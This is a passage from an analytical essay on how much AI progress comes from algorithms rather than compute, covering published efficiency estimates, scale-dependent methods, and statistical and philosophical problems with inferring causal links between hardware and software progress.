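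*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithms became about 22,000 times more efficient while training compute grew by a factor of about 10 million. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms supplied 38 per cent of the combined improvement and compute 62 per cent.

### Why the estimates for AI differ so much

Later estimates are mostly higher and no more certain. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, collects them in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter post from Epoch AI, a research organisation that gathers data on AI models. They include 2025 estimates by Aaron Scher and by Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) provides a third.

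| Source | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range given | Training covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 (95% interval) | Pre-training |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | 3-fold | 2 to 40 (95% interval) | Mostly pre-training |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6-fold | 1 to 50 (across model families) | Mostly pre-training |
| Scher, 2025 | 16-fold | 2 to 200 (80% interval, around an overall guess of 20) | Mostly pre-training |
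| Ho's best guess for Epoch AI, 2026 | 10-fold | 2 to 50 (80% interval) | All training |

The range for the 2024 study is much wider than the one its authors first published, because they recalculated it with updated data.

The estimates differ partly because they cover different things. Ho's guess of tenfold includes *post-training*, the later stages in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason at length before answering. Reasoning methods alone may have improved results on some benchmarks as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute would have. But few developers publish how much compute they use in post-training, so there is little data to support this part of the guess.

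Another part comes from how much of the progress each method credits to compute. The *Rosetta Stone* paper estimates this share most carefully. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, then looked for models that a developer had trained in several sizes with the same methods and data. Within such a family, the slope *k* of capability against the logarithm of compute measures the effect of compute alone. After subtracting compute's contribution, they found that leading models had gained another 0.297 units of capability a year. The average *k* was 0.168, so a year of better methods raised capability as much as multiplying compute by exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

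The estimate of 6 depends heavily on *k*, and only three model families were suitable for estimating it, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models in each. LLaMA 2 gives a *k* of 0.20 and a rate of about 4 a year, while LLaMA 3.1 gives 0.12 and about 20. A low *k* raises the estimate because it leaves more of the progress unexplained and makes each unexplained unit of capability equivalent to more compute. Following the models with the best methods for their compute, instead of the most capable models, also raises the central estimate, from 6 to about 9.

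A simpler method, which avoids *k*, is to pick a level of capability, find models that reached it at different dates, and measure how fast the compute they used fell. There are usually only a handful of such models, so one odd pair can dominate the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. As Ho points out in the Epoch AI post, at that rate the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year.

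Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raises a problem with the 2024 study that larger data sets would not fix. Developers choose how much compute to use, and they may base that choice partly on how good their methods are, which an outside researcher can't fully observe. If laboratories with unusually good methods use more compute, the biggest models also have the best methods, so the study overestimates the effect of compute and the residual comes out too small. If those laboratories get by with less compute instead, the residual comes out too large. Ho says this could be a devastating rebuttal of his own paper, and that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

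Even an unbiased residual may reflect something other than better algorithms. Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that much of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Developers used to train on lightly filtered web pages and now use heavily processed text, some of it written by other models. A related technique, distillation, trains a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance and needed 3 per cent of its training compute. Most of that reduction comes from leaving out the compute used to train the larger model, so the size of the residual depends partly on which compute the researcher counts.

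Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared improvements in models with improvements in data. For models, they went from the design of GPT-2, released in 2019, to that of OLMo-2, with newer optimizers, activation functions and other components. For data, they went from a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens (words or parts of words) from pages linked on Reddit to the much larger UltraFineWeb of 2025, which uses a trained classifier to select text. Data accounted for more of the progress, though they call it naive to conclude that the model work of those years was unimportant. Ho agrees that data matters but isn't sure it explains enough, because progress is still very fast in some studies that leave out distilled models and synthetic data. Millidge himself sees signs that algorithms proper have begun to contribute more, including reinforcement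 learning, new attention designs and a new optimizer called Muon.

Estimates can also agree by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three sources that give halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but notes that the first two are for training efficiency and the third is for the efficiency of running a finished model.

### Methods that work better at scale

If compute requirements fell tenfold a year, they would have fallen a million-fold in the roughly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model. Ho finds that hard to believe, since the two models are not very different in design. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments to look for the missing improvements. They took a small, 3.6-million-parameter version of the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, and replaced one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They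 then measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

| Modern component | Older alternative | Extra compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 1.17 times |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 times |
| Normalization before each layer | Normalization after each layer | 1.87 times |
| AdamW optimizer | Stochastic gradient descent | 1.67 times |
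| Cosine learning-rate schedule | Other common schedules | Less than 1.05 times |

These gains are small, and multiplying them together overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four of the changes at once, the model needed 1.33 times as much compute, whereas multiplying the separate results predicts 3.55 times as much. They also compared the complete modern model with an LSTM, a leading type of language network before the Transformer was introduced in 2017. The total improvement was 7.9 times, compared with a predicted 21.7 times.

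The table at the start of this section shows the same pattern. Removing the new hardware cuts the score by a factor of 50, and removing the new software cuts it by a factor of 10. Multiplying these gives 500, but the two upgrades together improved the score only 100-fold. Measuring a part's contribution by removing it from a finished system credits that part with everything that depends on it. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might work even worse than it did in a Model T.

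Gundlach and colleagues did not test three improvements for which there are published estimates: about 2 times for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network at once, 3 times for better data, and 1.6 times for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Including these brings the small-scale total to about 76 times. The 2024 estimate of 22,000 times is about 290 times larger, so Gundlach and colleagues asked whether some of the gains grow with scale.

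They trained Transformers of up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of up to 20.5 million, and plotted loss against compute. After they subtracted 1.9 for the error that no model can remove, the remaining loss followed a power law for each type, falling as compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's advantage therefore grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach the higher of two loss levels, and 29 times as much to reach the lower one. Based on the exponents, this ratio should grow about 2.4 times for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. A Transformer with the older components had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern one, so the refinements since 2017 seem to help by about the same factor at every scale.

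A second change whose benefit depends on scale is in how developers divide compute between a larger model and more training text. In an influential 2020 paper, Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase in compute into model size. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained a model called Chinchilla, found that model size and training data should grow about equally. Once models are large, the older advice becomes less efficient as scale increases. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching to the newer advice using published formulas, without knowing which advice each developer had followed.

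They then extrapolated the gains to a typical large training run of 2023, with 1.3 × 10²² operations. Moving from LSTMs to Transformers gave a 352-fold gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7-fold and all the scale-independent changes together 2.6-fold, for a total of about 3,360-fold. In logarithms, the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total, and the Transformer alone for 72 per cent. The total is still 6.5 times smaller than the earlier estimate of 22,000. The annual rates, 2.1-fold here and 2.83-fold for the earlier estimate, are harder to compare because they imply slightly different periods, of about 11 years and 9.6 years.

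The 88 per cent figure depends on how the interaction between algorithms and compute is credited. With only 10¹⁶ operations, the same innovations would give a gain of about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law delivers in ten years. The remaining factor of about 170 requires both the new methods and the large training run. Gundlach and colleagues count it as algorithmic progress, but someone who credited algorithms first, at the old scale, would count it as a benefit of compute.

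The choice of baseline matters as much. For example, the efficiency of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, grows by about 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, but shows no growth relative to ordinary Transformers because it stays at a constant factor of 2.

The total of 3,360 relies on extrapolation, because the LSTM experiments stop about five orders of magnitude short of the 2023 training run. The exponents have 95 per cent intervals of at most ±0.001, but these only describe how well the lines fit small models. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the total is to the exponents by widening and narrowing the gap between the LSTM and Transformer exponents by 25 per cent. When they kept the curves fixed at their measured values at 10¹⁶ operations, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent and left the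 rest of the formula alone, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The second test overstates the uncertainty, because it also changes the predictions at scales where they had measurements.

The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain in both tests, so that conclusion is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain. It is still uncertain because few people have tried to make LSTMs work well at scale. Better settings might narrow the gap, much as careful tuning has recently narrowed the gap between stochastic gradient descent and newer optimizers.

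Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), at the University of Chicago's XLab, ran a smaller test of the same idea in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*. They divided innovations into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help only with a lot of compute. In a cut-down GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters, three compute-independent innovations (layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention, a faster way of calculating attention) together gave a gain of about 3.5 times. The compute-dependent ones did nothing or made the model slightly worse. Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in a guest post for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, that compute-dependent innovations account for perhaps 99 per cent of the cumulative gain in efficiency.

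The experiment supports only part of that claim. The team did not train any large model in which the compute-dependent innovations helped. It took the large-scale gains of 10 to 50 times from earlier research, nearly all of it on the Transformer and its derivatives. One of the innovations that did not help, multi-query attention, is mainly meant to save memory, so a small model's loss is a poor test of it. The 3.5 figure may also depend partly on how the team measured compute, since FlashAttention saves running time without reducing the number of operations.

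Josephson also gives the practical example of DeepSeek-V3, whose final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's largest LLaMA 3.1 model. He attributes much of the saving to methods that work best at scale, but the two models differ in too many ways, including their data, for the comparison to confirm this.

### How the residual can mislead a forecast

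Cunningham and colleagues consider it conclusive that C = A × T is the wrong model. That seems strong for evidence from models with fewer than 30 million parameters, but their own extreme alternative makes clear what depends on it:

C = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(*A*, *T*) means the smaller of the two numbers. Better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them. Suppose researchers have already found algorithms worth *A* = 10,000 and find no more for three years, while compute grows tenfold a year and then stops.

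| Year | Compute *T* | Algorithms *A* | Capability *C* | Residual *C*/*T* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 (compute frozen) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

Nobody had discovered anything by the end of year 2, but an analyst who sees only compute and capability, and assumes C = A × T, would conclude that algorithms had been improving tenfold a year. The analyst would credit them with half of the 10,000-fold gain in capability and predict a capability of 10 million for year 3, even with compute frozen. Capability instead stays at 1 million, and would do so even if algorithms suddenly improved 100-fold in year 3, perhaps because of automated researchers.

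Suppose instead that algorithms improved in step with compute, from 10 to 100 to 1,000. The compute, capability and residual columns for years 0 to 2 would be the same, but without the algorithmic discoveries, capability in year 2 would have been only 10,000, or 99 per cent lower. The residual is therefore the same whether research produced nothing new or progress would have been far slower without it. Credit again depends on which improvement is counted first. In this second case, compute and algorithms get 50 per cent each if compute is first, but compute gets everything if algorithms are first, because better algorithms add nothing without more compute.

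Real AI development is probably not that extreme. Ho notes that capabilities kept improving in the year or so before his post, although training compute grew little. He thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. The equation also doesn't account for researchers who, when short of compute, look for methods that suit small training runs. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, treats the past importance of scale-dependent algorithms as only weak evidence that forecasts based on past progress are invalid. A better test would measure the same innovations at several scales, including large ones. The *Rosetta Stone* team wanted to check whether efficiency gains depend on scale, but did not have enough data and assumed that they don't.

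## Coincidence, common cause or causal link

Dividing the credit for an improvement between hardware and software doesn't explain why both improved over the same years. Statisticians have known for about a century that it can be badly misleading to infer a connection between two things because both rise over time, as hardware and software have for decades. Philosophers have a precise version of this inference.

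### Reichenbach's principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the idea in *The Direction of Time*, published posthumously in 1956. Hofer-Szabó quotes the short form in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause." For example, if both lamps in a room go out at once, we look for a blown fuse, because two bulbs rarely burn out at the same moment.

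The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) gives the exact version. Suppose events *A* and *B* happen together more often than they would by chance, so that P(*A* and *B*) > P(*A*) × P(*B*). According to the principle, either *A* causes *B*, or *B* causes *A*, or an earlier event *C* causes both. In the last case *C* meets four conditions, in which the vertical bar means "given":

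1. P(*A* and *B* | *C*) = P(*A* | *C*) × P(*B* | *C*)
2. P(*A* and *B* | not *C*) = P(*A* | not *C*) × P(*B* | not *C*)
3. P(*A* | *C*) > P(*A* | not *C*)
4. P(*B* | *C*) > P(*B* | not *C*)

The first two conditions mean that *C* "screens off" *A* from *B*. Once we know whether *C* happened, learning about *A* gives us no further information about *B*. The other two mean that *C* makes both events more likely. Together, the four conditions imply that *A* and *B* are correlated, so *C* accounts for the correlation.

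Reichenbach's example was a theatre troupe whose two leading actors often eat together. Suppose their restaurant serves tainted food on 10 per cent of nights, and each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise. Each is then ill on 17 per cent of nights. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on 2.9 per cent of nights, but in fact both are ill on 7.3 per cent. The illnesses are independent, however, among nights with tainted food and among nights without it.

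If hardware and software progress are correlated in Reichenbach's sense, his principle rules out the possibility that they progressed independently. We then only have to choose between a causal link, in one or both directions, and a common cause. But it isn't obvious that two rising curves are correlated in this sense.

### Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain

Elliott Sober argues in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* (2001) that the principle of the common cause is false. San Pedro's reassessment, which has the same main title, reproduces the figures from Sober's example.

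| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venetian sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| British bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.6 |

Sober's argument has four premises:

1. Both quantities rise steadily over the period.
2. Above-average sea levels are therefore correlated with above-average bread prices. In the table, both are above average in exactly the last four years. Each has a probability of 1/2, and so does the combination, whereas independence would make the combination 1/4.
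3. Neither quantity affects the other.
4. They have no common cause, because each rises for local reasons of its own.

If all four premises are true, there is a correlation without any of the causes that Reichenbach requires. Sober stipulates the third and fourth, so critics have mostly attacked the second. Calling the sample unrepresentative doesn't help, because more years of rising figures would show the same pattern.

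The economist Kevin Hoover replied in 2003 that the table shows only an association in a sample. Reichenbach's principle is about correlations in the probabilities that produced the sample, and sample frequencies reveal those probabilities only under certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares the usual case to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw is independent and the mix of colours stays the same, so the share of black balls drawn is a good estimate of the share in the urn. Sea levels are different because each year's level is close to the last and the average keeps changing. Series like this are called *nonstationary*.

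Extending Sober's table shows the problem. If the sea rises by one unit a year for another eight years, the average becomes 31, and none of the original eight years is above average any more. The probability of 1/2 that year 5 or year 8 helped to establish therefore depends on which years the table covers.

According to San Pedro, Daniel Steel accepts that the correlation between sea levels and bread prices may be genuine but attributes it to mixing two populations, one of early years and one of late years. San Pedro also discusses a proof by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues that adding events to a probability model can supply a formal common cause for any finite set of correlations. Such a cause may have no physical meaning. For example, "the year is in the second half of the period" meets all four of Reichenbach's probability conditions in Sober's table, though a date doesn't raise sea levels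 or bread prices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* points out that an event can meet the conditions without being a common cause.

A problem with Hoover's reply is that if we exclude all data in which one period resembles the last, we may also have to exclude the theatre troupe, since an actor who is ill tonight will probably be ill tomorrow. Reiss (2007), in *Time series, nonsense correlations and the principle of the common cause*, finds problems with attempts to explain the counterexample away and with attempts to show that it has no practical consequences. Sober accepts that a weaker principle would avoid the bread-price example, but he uses cases from evolutionary biology to reject that principle too.

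Sober thinks that the two quantities are correlated without a causal connection, while Hoover thinks that they are not correlated at all. But neither would infer a causal connection from the fact that both rise, and that agreement matters more here than whether the principle holds.

The apparent relationship weakens when yearly changes are compared instead of levels. The levels in Sober's table have a correlation coefficient of 0.99, where 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship. The seven yearly changes have a coefficient of only 0.47, which chance could easily produce with so few observations. Even this correlation depends on a single year, when the sea rose by 3 units instead of its usual 1 and the bread price happened to rise by 4.

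### Regressions between unrelated series

George Udny Yule described the same problem in 1926, in *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* In his example, the death rate and the share of English marriages held in the Church of England both fell between 1866 and 1911, with a correlation of 0.95.

Economists nevertheless kept publishing regressions between trending series. A regression fits a line that predicts one quantity from others, and a significance test then estimates whether chance alone could explain the fit. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, measured how often such tests go wrong. They generated pairs of unrelated *random walks*, series in which each value is the previous one plus a fresh random step. A test at the 5 per cent level should have given a false positive in about 5 of 100 pairs, but with walks of 50 steps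 it did so in about three quarters of them. The test statistic averaged 4.5, when it should have averaged about 0.8. To keep false positives to 5 per cent, a researcher would have needed a threshold of 11.2 instead of the usual 2.

They then tried to explain one random walk with up to five unrelated ones, and repeated this with the changes from one step to the next.

| Number of unrelated explanatory series | False findings, levels | Average share of variation "explained", levels | False findings, changes |
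|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 26% | 8% |
| 2 | 78% | 34% | 4% |
| 3 | 93% | 46% | 2% |
| 4 | 95% | 55% | 10% |
| 5 | 96% | 59% | 6% |

Someone who tried to explain software progress with five irrelevant economic series that wander over time would nearly always find a "significant" relationship. Testing the changes in the series instead gave roughly the right number of false findings. But when Granger and Newbold added independent noise to each random walk, tests on the changes still found relationships about twice as often as they should have.

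One real case they cite has about as many observations as a typical record of computing progress. D. K. Sheppard regressed British consumption from 1947 to 1962 on the money stock and a measure of spending. In levels, the equation explained 99 per cent of the variation, after a correction for the number of variables. In yearly changes, the corrected figure was −3 per cent, so the equation explained nothing.

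### Cointegration and Granger causality

Working with changes instead of levels sometimes throws away information. In 1987, Robert Engle and Clive Granger developed a way to use the information in the levels. Two wandering series are *cointegrated* if some weighted combination of them doesn't wander. Sewell's *Cointegration* gives the example of a stock market index and its futures contract. Each follows a random walk, but the gap between them keeps returning to its usual size. The gap between two unrelated random walks can grow without limit.

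If the logarithms of hardware and software performance were cointegrated, coincidence would be an unlikely explanation, but a common cause would produce the same result. If demand for computing wandered up and down and both technologies followed it in fixed proportions, the gap between them would be stable even if neither affected the other.

A real causal link can also exist without cointegration. Suppose hardware passes half of its growth to software, and the other half of software's growth comes from its own discoveries, which arrive irregularly. Those discoveries accumulate and never reverse, so the two series drift apart even though a hardware slowdown would slow software. The tests can also be unreliable. Engel's *Long-Run PPP May Not Hold After All* simulated long series of exchange rates and prices, and found that unit-root and cointegration tests could seriously mislead by missing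 a wandering component large enough to matter economically.

*Granger causality*, which Granger proposed in 1969, is a test of prediction. Hardware "Granger-causes" software if past hardware helps to predict software better than software's own past does. In its simplest form, the researcher fits

software this year = *a* + *b* × (software last year) + *c* × (hardware last year) + error

and checks whether *c* differs from zero. A test in the other direction swaps hardware and software.

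One variable can Granger-cause another without affecting it. A falling barometer helps to predict a storm, even to someone who knows yesterday's weather, but a drop in air pressure causes both. Similarly, if a surge of investment reached chip makers two years before it reached programmers, hardware would Granger-cause software even if neither affected the other. Anticipation can also reverse the order of cause and effect. Programmers who prepare for a chip that the manufacturer has announced may release their software first, and software will then seem to cause hardware. With yearly data, an effect that takes three months shows up in the same year as its cause, so the test cannot determine which came first.

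### Thirty points on a straight line

All these methods need variation, but steady exponential growth has very little. It is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and any two rising straight lines have a correlation of exactly 1, so the correlation is the same in all three worlds from the first section.

The Granger test does no better. Suppose the logarithms of hardware and software both start at 0 and rise by *g* a year. The equation above then fits perfectly with *a* = *g*, *b* = 1 and *c* = 0, which would mean that hardware has no influence, but also with *a* = *g*, *b* = 0 and *c* = 1, which would mean that software follows hardware entirely. Any other *b* and *c* that add up to 1 also work, however many years the data cover.

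Real records do fluctuate, but slow fluctuations add less information than the number of observations suggests. Granger and Newbold note that in a smooth series of, say, twenty terms, another term adds very little because it is so similar to the one before. A formula that they take from the statistician Maurice Kendall shows how little. Suppose two unrelated series fluctuate around fixed levels, and each year's deviation carries over into the next with strength φ, between 0 and 1. For estimating their correlation, *T* years of data are worth about

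*T* × (1 − φ²)/(1 + φ²)

independent observations. With φ at 0.9, twenty years are worth about two. In such data, one unrelated series "explains" 47 per cent of the variation in the other on average.

As with the freeze in the first section, a single year in which something slowed only hardware could separate possibilities that decades of steady growth leave open. If both had been growing at 40 per cent and hardware growth dropped to 10 per cent, software growth would also fall to 10 per cent if hardware drove it completely. It would fall to 25 per cent if half of it came from hardware, and stay at 40 per cent if the two were independent.

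Ordinary yearly fluctuations are a weaker substitute. Suppose half of any unusual hardware growth reaches software within the year, and software's own fluctuations are twice as large as hardware's. The correlation between their yearly changes is then about 0.24. With 30 years of data, a test at the 5 per cent level would detect this link only about a quarter of the time, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 130 years. Failing to find a link in 30 years of data is therefore weak evidence that hardware and software improve independently. Much of the solver record contains even less information, because the experimenters compared only an old and a new version, which gives an average growth rate but not the yearly fluctuations around it.

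### Why would the rates match?

The two quantities in Sober's example only move in the same direction, but hardware and algorithms also seem to improve at similar rates. In 2013 the economist Robin Hanson argued that this similarity needs an explanation. Computer hardware had become about a million times cheaper over four decades, halving in price every two years, and few other useful products had become cheaper nearly as fast. Algorithms seemed to have improved at a rate within a factor of two of that. For sparse linear systems, which are large sets of equations in which most coefficients are zero, he quoted gains over 25 years of 10,000 times from hardware and a million times from software. For simulating many bodies that attract each other, the gains over 30 years were 10 million times from hardware and 10 billion times from software.

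Hanson found the match surprising because the industries work so differently. Huge companies develop chips through closely coordinated internal research, while many small groups improve algorithms by watching and copying each other, mostly to solve their own problems. He considered four explanations.

The first explanation was that digital technologies improve faster because developers can reason about them formally. This would be a very general common cause, and Hanson doubted it because many other digital technologies improve more slowly. The second was also a common cause: both groups use software in their work, so better software tools speed up both. Hanson replied that accounts of the two fields don't treat tools as very important. For chips, he may have dismissed this explanation too quickly, given how strongly the council's 2010 report emphasized design software.

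The other two were one-way links. Gains in algorithms might cause gains in hardware, though this was not what Hanson had heard from people in the field. Or gains in hardware might cause gains in algorithms, which he thought most plausible. Researchers may always have plenty of ideas for better algorithms but too little computing power to explore most of them, so better hardware lets them try more. Hanson later added that programmers may already know algorithms that are only useful on bigger machines.

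If hardware drives algorithms, a government that wants faster computing should fund hardware research, because the algorithms will follow anyway, perhaps a little later. Hanson also concluded that, in that case, algorithms would be less likely to make huge gains by improving themselves.

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who forecasts AI progress, argued that growth in computing power was the main driver of algorithmic progress. A reader objected that Barnett had considered only explanations in which computing power affects algorithms, when a third factor could drive both, such as the rate of economic growth or the speed at which people learn, researchers communicate or new technology spreads. Barnett found this somewhat plausible but asked why, in that case, other technologies with the same cause had not grown at similar rates.

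Barnett's reply works well against broad causes such as economic growth, which also affects farming and construction, but not against causes specific to computing, such as rising demand for computers. A shared cause also doesn't have to produce equal rates of progress. The same increase in funding could double progress in one field and barely affect it in another where good ideas are harder to find.

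Ege Erdil has worked out how a shared budget could produce similar rates. He starts from the observation that in many fields, about half of the improvement comes from using more resources and half from using them better. In his model, performance is the product of several factors, such as the amount of hardware and the efficiency of software. Each factor *F* has the growth rate

growth of *F* = θ × *F*^(−β) × *I*^λ

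where *I* is the investment in that factor. The exponent β measures how much harder progress becomes as *F* rises, λ measures how much extra investment helps, and θ is a constant. Suppose the whole budget grows at a steady rate *g* and people divide it so that the last dollar does equal good everywhere. In steady growth, investment in each factor also grows at *g*. For *F* to grow steadily, the extra investment has to offset the increasing difficulty exactly, so

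growth of *F* = *g* × λ/β

If the budget grows by 10 per cent a year, a factor with λ/β equal to 1 improves by 10 per cent a year, and one with λ/β equal to 2 improves by 20 per cent. Two factors with similar ratios improve at similar rates, though neither affects the other. The growing budget is their common cause. Any fixed division of the budget, even a poor one, leads to the same growth rates.

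The model still leaves a coincidence unexplained. It accounts for the similar growth rates of hardware and software only if λ/β is similar for both, and Erdil admits that he has no good reason to expect this in advance. His own figures for computer vision don't fit closely either. If the returns to spending on compute are 1, an even split requires the returns to software research to be about 1 as well. He cites an estimate by Tom Davidson of 2.5, which would give software about 71 per cent of the progress, while his own estimate of the algorithmic share was 40 per cent. The argument also applies poorly to a small field such as linear programming, because no single budget covers both solver development and the world's chip research.

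### How close is the match?

The closeness of the two growth rates is by itself weak evidence of a connection, because "within a factor of two" is a generous standard for growth rates. In the many-body example, it allows software to have gained a thousand times more than hardware. If technologies' growth rates were spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 5 and 50 per cent a year, two rates picked at random would be within a factor of two of each other about half the time. Coincidence doesn't explain why both rates are so high, though, which was also part of Hanson's puzzle.

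Erdil's definition of an even split is also loose. He counts a 75 to 25 split, which comes from pessimistic estimates of growth in China, as comparable shares. In his and Besiroglu's study of image classifiers, the range for the algorithmic share was so wide that it was always likely to include one half.

People also tend to measure algorithmic progress in fields that are known for it. Hanson's evidence included a set of physics simulations that a researcher had chosen in hindsight because their software had improved. Sherry and Thompson's survey of 113 problems avoids this bias, and there the match with hardware progress largely disappears, since the algorithms for around half of the problems had barely improved. Some algorithms can't improve much further, because a program that has to look at every item in a list needs at least as many steps as there are items. Hardware has had no such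 limit for most of its history.

Even in a well-studied field such as mixed-integer programming, whether software and hardware gains match depends on how they are measured. Over roughly two decades, the highest published software gain is more than 10,000 times the lowest, and the same is true for hardware. Picking one figure from each range could therefore show a close match or a large mismatch in either direction.

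Selection and loose measurement probably explain much of the apparent coincidence. Hardware and algorithms could still be linked, but the case for a link has to rest on other evidence, such as whether researchers with more computing power find better algorithms.

### Did serial algorithms slow down?

Hanson's preferred explanation has the advantage of making predictions. By 2013, processors were no longer getting much faster at *serial* work, where each step must wait for the one before, but they were still improving at *parallel* work, where many steps run at once. If hardware drives algorithms, serial algorithms should have begun to improve more slowly while parallel ones kept their pace. Hanson also predicted a comparable slowdown in parallel algorithms once limits on power consumption slow parallel hardware.

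Linear-programming solvers are a reasonable place to look because the simplex method, the classic way to solve linear programs, is hard to run in parallel. Bixby's measurements and those of Koch and colleagues cover overlapping periods.

| Linear programming | 1988–2004 | About 2001–2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware gain | 1,600 times | 20 times |
| Time for hardware speed to double | 1.5 years | about 4½ years |
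| Software gain | 3,300 times | 9 times |
| Time for software speed to double | 1.4 years | about 6 years |

Hardware and software progress both slowed sharply, as Hanson's explanation predicts. The hardware figure for the later period mostly reflects serial speed, because Koch and colleagues measured it with an old solver that makes little use of extra cores.

But each technology changes pace only once here, so Sober's problem applies to these slowdowns as it does to rises. Progress in linear-programming software could have slowed because developers had already found the large improvements, regardless of what happened to chips. The measurements for the two periods also use different test problems and methods, which may explain part of the drop.

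Other software slowed less. Mixed-integer solvers doubled in speed about every three and a half years in the later period, faster than the hardware they ran on. Between 2013 and 2021, well after serial speeds had levelled off, the chess program Stockfish doubled in efficiency about every 1.6 years, while home processors took about 2.7 years to double their speed at running it. These cases don't clearly contradict the prediction, because both kinds of program can use several cores and Stockfish's later gains include a neural network that took a lot of computing to train. But the prediction is hard to test if almost any program that kept improving counts as parallel.

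Clock speeds stopped rising quickly in the mid-2000s, midway through the later period, so comparing the period's start and end also can't show whether software slowed before or after hardware did. A better test would track serial and parallel algorithms for the same problems, version by version, from the 1990s onwards. If hardware drives algorithms, the serial algorithms should have started to fall behind the parallel ones soon after the mid-2000s, while a general shortage of new ideas would have slowed both kinds together.

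## How better hardware can produce better software, and the reverse

Hardware progress could drive software progress by several routes, and each should leave different evidence. Faster machines could let researchers run more experiments, make methods that need a lot of computation practical, or change which methods researchers look for. In the other direction, software could help engineers design better chips or get more work out of existing ones. Better systems could also earn revenue that buys more hardware.

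### More experiments

Researchers can rarely predict which change to an AI model will help, so they try many. Developers spend heavily on *experimental compute*, the computation used for research runs rather than for training the released model, as we would expect if those trials matter. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth of this paid for the final training runs of models it released. The rest covered experiments, the generation of artificial training data and other research. The total comes from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so it includes a projection for the last quarter.

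Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies, which disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Final runs took 22.6 per cent of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3 per cent at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the actual computation is probably lower than their share of spending. Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies behind the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what worked, but only MiniMax's figures were consistent with this.

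Heavy spending shows that developers value experiments, but not how much progress they would lose by running fewer. Perhaps more researchers could make up for the lost experiments by planning the remaining ones better. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure this with the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how far a company shifts from one input to another when their relative price changes. If researchers' pay doubles relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 1 will use twice as much compute per researcher, and one with σ = 2.58 about six times as much. A company with σ = 0 won't change the mix, because each researcher needs a fixed amount of compute. Economists call inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below.

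Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model is

ln(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*r*)

where *K* is research compute, *H* the number of employees, *w* the wage and *r* the price of compute. Their second model counts experiments at close to the size of the company's released models. When those models become ten times larger, the same number of experiments needs ten times as much compute. This adds training compute to the equation as another explanatory variable.

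| Data used | σ, research compute | σ, near-full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
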